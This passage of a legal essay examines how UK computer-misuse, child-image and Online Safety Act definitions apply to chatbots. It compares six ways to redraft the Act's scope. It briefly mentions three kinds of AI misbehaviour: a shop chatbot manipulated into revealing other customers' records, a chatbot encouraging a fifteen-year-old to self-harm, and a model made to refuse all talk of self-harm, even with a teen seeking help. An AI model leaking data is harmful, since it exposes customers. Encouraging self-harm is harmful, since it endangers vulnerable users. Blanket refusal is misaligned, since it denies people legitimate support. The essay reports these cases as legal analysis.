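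The High Court reversed that decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone with an email server impliedly consents to receiving emails, as a householder consents to callers walking up the path. But he said the householder does not consent to a burglar, or to someone who chokes the letter box with rubbish. He suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission to start Avalanche. The case went back to the youth court, where Lennon pleaded guilty.

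The same test would probably apply to a person who manipulates a shop's public chatbot into revealing other customers' records. The shop invites questions, so typing a message is authorised, but nobody would expect the shop to agree to that request. Because "unauthorised" depends on the owner's wishes, the word can apply to new kinds of service, but somebody accused of a crime may have to guess what the owner would have said.

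The term "modification" had a more serious weakness than the one *Lennon* exposed. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable by sending it more traffic than it can handle, and if the traffic fills the line leading to a computer, nothing on the computer changes. The All Party Internet Group found that prosecutors' own advice in 2002 expressed doubt that section 3 covered every such attack, and a telecoms company and the internet providers' trade association knew of attacks that went uninvestigated because nobody could identify a crime. The group thought the Act already covered many of these attacks, but recommended an explicit offence so that the outcome would not depend on the attacker's technique.

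Parliament rewrote section 3 through the Police and Justice Act 2006. The offence is now an "unauthorised act in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair its operation or hinder access to it, or is reckless about doing so, and it does not require any modification. An act includes a series of acts, which also defeats Lennon's argument that each email should be treated separately.

The broader wording also brings risks. MacEwan pointed out that the international agreements behind the change required countries to criminalise only "serious" hindering, and that Parliament had left out the word "serious". Ministers extended the offence to recklessness late in the bill's passage, and the maximum sentence rose from five years to ten. The All Party Internet Group had worried about broadcasters who mention a website and accidentally crash it by sending millions of viewers there. Those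 broadcasters should be safe, because the accused must know that the act is unauthorised. Protesters who agree to load a company's website at the same moment, using ordinary browsers, have less protection.

### Photographs without a camera

Some older criminal laws did apply to computers. The Protection of Children Act 1978 made it an offence to take, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, and defined a photograph to include a copy of one. In the early 1990s Alban Fellows, a computer specialist at the University of Birmingham, used his employer's computer to store an archive of abuse images that other people could view over the internet. *Data stored in computer are "photographs"* (Goldberg, 1996) explains that the court had to decide whether images stored this way were photographs under an Act that predated the technology.

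The Court of Appeal held in *R v Fellows and Arnold* (1996) that the files were copies of photographs. A disc is not itself a photograph, because it holds no visible picture. But the Act did not limit the form a copy could take, and the data represented the original photograph in another form. The court also held that making the files available for download was enough to distribute or show them, although Fellows had sent nothing himself.

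The prosecutors in *Gold* had also asked a court to treat electronic data as something people used to keep on paper. "Copy" worked in *Fellows* where "recorded or stored" had failed in *Gold* because a copy depends only on its relation to an original, and the files on Fellows's computer lasted. But the model's weights in *Getty* were not an infringing copy because they had never contained the pictures, and an abuse image made from scratch on a computer is not a copy because there is no original photograph.

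Parliament had dealt with that problem before the appeal by extending the 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs" in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. The judgment reproduced by Crimeline (2018) quotes the definition, which covers any image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made with computer graphics or otherwise. The terms "photograph" and "pseudo-photograph" also include data that can be converted into either.

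The drafters were thinking of people who pasted a child's face onto an adult's body, but their wording also covers a realistic abuse image from a generative model, because the test is how the picture looks, regardless of how it was made. No real child has to appear in it. The Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives that impression, even if some physical features are an adult's. In October 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images.

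The test also excludes some images. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), a man had taped part of a photograph of a naked woman onto a photograph of a girl. According to Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesnt make a pseudo photograph*, a magistrates' court convicted him, but the High Court quashed the conviction because the object looked like two photographs stuck together rather than one. The judges thought a photocopy might have qualified. An obvious cartoon falls outside the definition for the same reason, and Parliament created a separate offence of possessing such images in 2009. A chatbot's sexual story about a child also falls outside the definition because it is not an image.

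Judges have read the verb "make" in the 1978 Act as broadly as the noun. In 1999 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal of Jonathan Bowden, who had downloaded and printed indecent images from the internet. According to The Independent, it held that he had "made" photographs because each download created a new one. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the same court held that calling up an image on a screen could be enough, whether it stayed there for a second or much longer. By contrast, Lord Brandon had cleared the Prestel hackers because the computer held their passwords too briefly. Much of the difference comes from Parliament's choice of verb, since a person can make something that lasts only a moment but cannot sensibly be said to store it.

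Somebody who asks a chatbot for a realistic child abuse image and gets one has therefore made a pseudo-photograph, even if nobody else sees it. The 1978 Act has no equivalent of the words "another user", the wording that kept Ofcom from investigating the images that the separate Grok app generated. The company behind the model is harder to prosecute because the offence requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. The developer of a general-purpose model usually knows nothing about a particular request.

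Prosecutors could argue that the model's weights are data "capable of conversion" into a pseudo-photograph. That phrase does not require the weights to contain a picture, so the argument is stronger than Getty's was. But accepting it would make almost every capable image generator illegal to possess, and a court would be very reluctant to find that Parliament had done so in 1994. The new British offence covering AI models optimised to create abuse images gives prosecutors a much better way to charge the people who build those models.

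## Which words in a definition decide whether a chatbot is covered?

A drafter can find out which words matter by changing them one at a time. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* is a good clause to test this way because only a few words exclude standalone chatbots. It covers a service if content that a user generates, uploads or shares there "may be encountered by another user, or users, of the service". Each of the six changes below alters one element of the Act's scope, with a second edit only where the change can't work without one.

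A change to the definition succeeds if it brings in the four kinds of chatbot and the Act's duties then apply to the message that encouraged the fifteen-year-old to hurt herself. We assume that she was chatting in private and that the model ran no search. We can check what else a change would bring in by applying it to an online spellchecker, a single-player game that runs over the internet, and a help bot on a shop's website. None of these is a user-to-user service today, because their users don't encounter each other's content.

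### Drop "another user"

If the definition covered any service on which users may encounter user-generated content, including their own, a standalone chatbot would be in scope as soon as somebody typed a question and saw it on the screen. So would a help bot and a spellchecker, whose users upload text and read it back. A game would be in scope if players could make anything in it. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* lists creating and manipulating avatars, objects and environments among the ways people interact in games. Private photo albums and note-taking apps would also be covered.

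The words "another user" also appear in section 55, which defines user-generated content. If a drafter changed only section 3, chatbot companies would become regulated providers, but their duties would have no user-generated content to cover. If both sections were changed, the girl's confession would certainly be user-generated content, because she typed it, but the chatbot's reply would count only if she had generated it by applying a tool. The company might therefore have to protect her from harmful content in her own messages but not in the chatbot's replies. It is unclear whether Grok's public replies would count, for the same reason.

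### Count the provider's own tool as a user

Section 55 treats a bot as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control it. If a drafter deleted the condition about control and applied the rule to section 3 as well, the chatbot would become a user, the girl "another user", and its message to her user-generated content. These changes would cover all four kinds of chatbot and their replies, public or private. They would also settle the argument about character services, because it would no longer matter whether the company controls the character.

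The deletion causes problems elsewhere in the Act. The remaining condition is circular for a standalone chatbot. The chatbot is a user only if it interacts with user-generated content, but what a person types to it is user-generated content only if another user may encounter it, and the only possible other user is the chatbot. A drafter could remove the circularity by referring to "anything a user enters".

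The exemptions are a bigger problem, because Parliament wrote them with people in mind. A service is exempt from the Act if the only user-generated content it allows is email, text messages or one-to-one live speech. Ofcom describes one-to-one live speech as live audio between two users, without written messages or video. If the chatbot is a user, a companion app that only talks aloud fits that description and is exempt. A companion that works entirely by text message would also be exempt.

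Shops could lose an exemption if their software counted as a user. Under section 55(7) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, "provider content" includes what a provider publishes through its own automated tools, but excludes anything user-generated. Suppose a shop's software summarises customers' reviews, and customers can comment on the summary. Those comments are exempt now because they concern the shop's own content. If the software were a user, its summary would be user-generated and the comments would probably fall within the Act.

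The spellchecker and help bot would also be covered, since both respond to what a user enters. So would a game whose characters react to what the player types, but not one whose characters recite fixed lines.

### Accept search results in any format

The EU's Digital Services Act covers search results "in any format", and the UK Act has no equivalent words. Adding them to the UK Act would make clear that a model-written summary is a search result. Ofcom already treats tools that "modify, augment or facilitate" the delivery of search results as part of a search service, and the law firm Taylor Wessing reads the Act similarly, so the new words would mainly protect that interpretation if a company challenged it in court.

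They would not extend coverage to any new kind of chatbot. If the model composed an answer without searching, the answer's format is irrelevant, so the duties would still not apply to the girl's message.

The new words could affect help bots more. The Act excludes a service that searches just one website or database, but a shop's bot may look in both a product catalogue and a separate delivery database. That arguably counts as searching two databases already, and with the new words a conversational sentence about a late parcel would clearly be a search result. The drafter could avoid this by also copying the EU's requirement that the service search, in principle, all websites. But the Act would then no longer cover a health chatbot that consults ten chosen advice sites.

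### Add a residual category

A drafter could follow Australia and extend Part 3 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* to every internet service that the other definitions don't cover. Section 228 defines an internet service as one available through the internet, including in combination with an electronic communications service such as a telephone network. The extended category would cover standalone chatbots, and probably also a companion chatbot that people call on an ordinary phone, which Canada's definition seems to miss. It would also cover spellcheckers, games, help bots, and every newspaper or charity website.

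Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act already covers more than 100,000 services, and perhaps many more. Smith's (2026) post on the internet law blog Cyberleagle, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cited a government estimate that 25,000 of the providers in scope are in the UK and that 80% of those have fewer than ten employees. A residual category would add the businesses whose customers don't interact with each other online.

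The Norwegian holiday blog is less likely to be covered in Britain than in Australia, because the UK's Online Safety Act covers foreign services only if they have links with the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK who can use it.

The risk test would need rewriting to cover chatbots, because the Act assesses risk from a service's user-generated content or search content, and a standalone chatbot has neither. A foreign companion app with a few hundred British teenagers could therefore belong to the residual category and still escape the Act. The duties have the same gap because they also apply to those two types of content. The drafter would have to specify what content services in the new category are responsible for, which the word "residual" does not do.

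### Define scope by the content produced

The Act already uses this approach for pornography. A drafter could extend it to any service that can produce other listed material, such as content that encourages self-harm. All four kinds of chatbot would then be in scope, unless a company could show that its safeguards reliably prevented such content. A drafter could also widen the rule in the Act's *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions* that whoever makes a generating tool available controls its output. The rule now applies to only two subsections, and widening it would help to settle who is responsible.

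Whether the three ordinary products are covered would depend on how they work. A spellchecker that underlines mistakes can't encourage anybody to do anything, but one that rewrites paragraphs with a language model can, depending on the text a user gives it. A help bot that offers a menu of set answers would not be covered, while one that composes its own answers probably would be, because customers can lead it onto subjects other than parcels. The same distinction applies to characters in a game.

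A definition based only on content would also cover material that people wrote, including online novels and song lyrics. A drafter could exclude these by requiring that software generated the content. Ministers' power under section 216A includes this requirement and names AI. The News International describes the government's proposal as covering "user-facing generative AI services", which would include the rewriting spellchecker but not a company that only supplies a model to other businesses. To avoid naming AI, a drafter could borrow a condition from Canada's bill that the operator has not fully determined the responses in advance. That condition excludes the menu of set answers and would still make sense if another technology replaced language models.

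This approach works well for pornographic images because a company usually knows whether its service makes them. A company will find it harder to know every kind of encouragement its model might produce, and therefore whether its service is covered.

### Define scope by whether children are likely to use the service

Section 36 of the Act requires providers already in scope to assess whether children are likely to use their service. If that assessment instead decided which services were in scope, the main AI assistants would be covered whether or not they search the web, because Ofcom found that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots. Most games would also be covered, as would any spellchecker that pupils use for essays. A help bot would be covered on a toy shop's website but not on a mortgage broker's.

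If the Act covered only services that children can access, a company could avoid it by keeping children out with effective age checks. Adults who confide in that company's companion app would then lose any protection the Act might give them. So would people whose photographs are uploaded to a nudification site that checks its customers' ages. The test of children's access works better in its current role, which is to decide which regulated services owe extra duties.

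Ministers are taking a different approach to their planned ban on social media for under-16s. Smith quotes a minister telling MPs in November that it will cover user-to-user platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. The Culture Secretary has suggested that it might also cover online marketplaces with messaging. A fourteen-year-old could then lose access to a second-hand clothes site but still be able to use a standalone chatbot, unless ministers restrict the chatbot under their other powers.

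### What the changes bring in

The table shows the result of each change. "The message" is still the private one to the fifteen-year-old.

| Change to the Act | Chatbots in scope | Do the duties cover the message? | Online spellchecker | Single-player online game | Shop's help bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Built-in, character service and most search-enabled | No, though disputed on a character service | Out | Out | Out, unless it searches several databases |
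| Drop "another user" | All four | Only if she "generated" the reply | In | In if players can make something | In |
| Count the provider's tool as a user | All four, except voice-only or text-message companions | Yes | In | In if characters respond to what players enter | In |
| Accept search results in any format | No new kind | No | Out | Out | More clearly in if it searches several databases |
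| Add a residual category | All four | Only if the drafter defines new regulated content | In | In | In |
| Define scope by content produced | All four, unless safeguards are reliable | Yes | In if it rewrites text | In if a model writes the dialogue | In if it composes answers |
| Define scope by children's likely use | Any that children are likely to use | Only if the drafter defines new regulated content | In if pupils use it | Usually in | Depends on the shop |

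Counting the chatbot as a user helps the girl most while using the fewest words, but it also covers almost as many harmless products as removing "another user" would. Defining scope by content excludes many of those products but creates more uncertainty for companies.

### Would the duties make sense?

Rei-Anderson pointed out that bringing a chatbot into scope does not make the duties suit it. If the chatbot counts as a user, for example, the company's risk assessment would have to consider how widely content may spread. Content in a private chat doesn't spread, so the company could rate itself low risk on that measure while its model sent much the same message to thousands of teenagers in separate chats.

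Systems for reporting and removing posts also suit chatbots poorly, because there is no bystander to see a dangerous message and report it, as there might be on a social network. DCMS notes that a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents to see and for regulators to find. Taylor Wessing considered takedown and complaints systems "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots and suggested looking at the methods services use for livestreams, where moderators also have to act in real time.

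Better duties would cover what the company controls. Rei-Anderson lists controls including a model's default instructions, limits on use, and automatic moderation of inputs and outputs. A regulator could require companies to test, before release, how a model answers a suicidal teenager, and to check risky replies before the user sees them. These duties would still miss some harm, because a chatbot can harm people without producing any single message that is harmful in itself.

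Counting the tool as a user helps bring chatbots within the law's scope, but the company then takes on duties that Parliament wrote for people's posts, which suit a chatbot poorly. A new category, like the one ministers propose, takes more drafting but avoids this mismatch.

### Do specific laws make legislators look again?

Koops and Reed are cautious about neutral drafting, and the earlier cases support them. The EU's old telecoms definition named no technology, yet it covered SkypeOut but not Gmail. The American definition of an autodialer named no product either, and it is now largely obsolete.

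The American scholars Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law in 2010, and Brad Greenberg, writing mainly about copyright in 2016, argued that technology-specific laws can be better than general ones because they force legislators to look again when technology changes. A general law can stay in force for decades without anyone asking whether its policy suits new technology.

In *Edison*, the telegraph Acts were so general that the Post Office gained control over telephone exchanges without Parliament debating whether it should. In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was loose enough for the FCC to change its position on broadband repeatedly, and Congress never had to settle the question. Where courts refused to stretch a law, legislators sometimes acted quickly. The British Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act about two years after *Gold*, and Canada changed its criminal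 law five years after *McLaughlin*.

Legislators don't always revisit a definition promptly. Congress took eight years after *Fortnightly* to rewrite copyright law for cable, and it has not replaced the autodialer definition since *Duguid* in 2021. The second delay has hurt people who receive unwanted calls.

The Online Safety Act also complicates the argument, because its definition of a user-to-user service names no technology and so is not specific in the way that Ohm and Greenberg had in mind. The definition still left an obvious gap, and within three months of Ofcom's statement about Grok, Parliament had given ministers a power to fill it. Legislators looked again because of a conspicuous failure, which can come from a neutral definition with a strict condition as easily as from one that names a technology.

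Ohm and Greenberg are more convincing about laws whose reach involves a choice that somebody ought to make openly, such as who may run a telephone network, than about laws meant to stop products harming children. A gap in a child-safety law leaves children unprotected until the legislature acts.

### Lists and duties of care

Two people who helped shape the Online Safety Act have defended its general approach. They were among four such witnesses in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of evidence from 3 November. Sir Jeremy Wright, culture secretary when the government produced its online harms White Paper, said ministers could choose between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty of care, a general obligation to protect people from foreseeable harm. He preferred the duty because a list "becomes out of date almost as soon as you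 have finished writing it". Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who had helped persuade him, agreed that principles help with future-proofing. Both acknowledged that they were judging their own work.

Computer misuse laws support leaving some terms undefined. Britain's Computer Misuse Act does not define "computer", and the term has covered new devices without being amended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does define it, and the definition still excludes automated typewriters.

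Wright and Woods were defending how the Act tells companies to behave, but a duty of care binds only the companies in scope, and the Act sets its scope with a short list of services. On Wright's argument, that list was the part most likely to become outdated. Parliament passed the Act almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

Woods also gave evidence that weakens the case for general duties. She had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but its codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions. Neither would do much for the girl. If British regulators tend to act on what a statute specifies, a general duty on chatbot companies could produce the same two measures. The Australian regulator, however, wrote rules for chatbots under an Act that never mentions them, so the result seems to depend on the regulator as well as the wording.

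Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, complained that Ofcom interprets its powers too narrowly. He said Ofcom had told the Lords committee that platforms have no duty to scan proactively for illegal content. He thought the Act's duty to prevent access plainly requires them to. Canada's bill avoids this disagreement by stating that operators need not search proactively.

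### Knowing in advance what the law requires

The dispute between Collins and Ofcom illustrates Smith's main objection. The rule of law and the European Convention on Human Rights require a law to be foreseeable, so people must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they have to do to comply. If a former minister for the bill and the regulator disagree about something as basic as scanning, a company with eight employees can hardly be sure what the law requires. Smith's post expressly leaves out the plans for AI services, but the objection applies to them too. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, wants the new regulations to be "effective, proportionate, and future proof" (Reuters), and making them future proof encourages general wording.

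General words can be predictable, though. Judges have had little difficulty with "computer". "Unauthorised" caused the trouble in *Bignell*, *Allison* and *Lennon* because its meaning depends on what the owner would have allowed. *Aereo* caused similar uncertainty because the majority relied partly on how closely a service resembled cable television.

Of the six changes, the residual category is the broadest and also the easiest to predict, since every company knows whether it runs an internet service. It is much harder to judge in advance whether a model might encourage self-harm, and the likelihood that children will use a product can change with their tastes. Even when a company can predict that a law covers it, it may not be able to predict what duties it will have.

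Smith adds that the law must be foreseeable for users as well as companies, because a platform that is unsure of its duties may remove lawful speech. A chatbot company is more likely to make its model refuse to discuss a subject. If the company can't tell where support ends and encouragement begins, it may block all discussion of self-harm, even with a teenager who wants help to stop.

Smith expects online safety law to swing between flexibility and prescription, and between delegation and control by Parliament. Codes of practice are supposed to reconcile these. Schedule 4 of the Act requires Ofcom to make its codes clear and detailed enough for providers to know what the measures involve in practice. Writing them takes time, because Ofcom must consult, gather evidence, consider human rights and hear from companies. If ministers give chatbot companies general duties in 2027, the companies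 may have to wait for a code before they know what to change.
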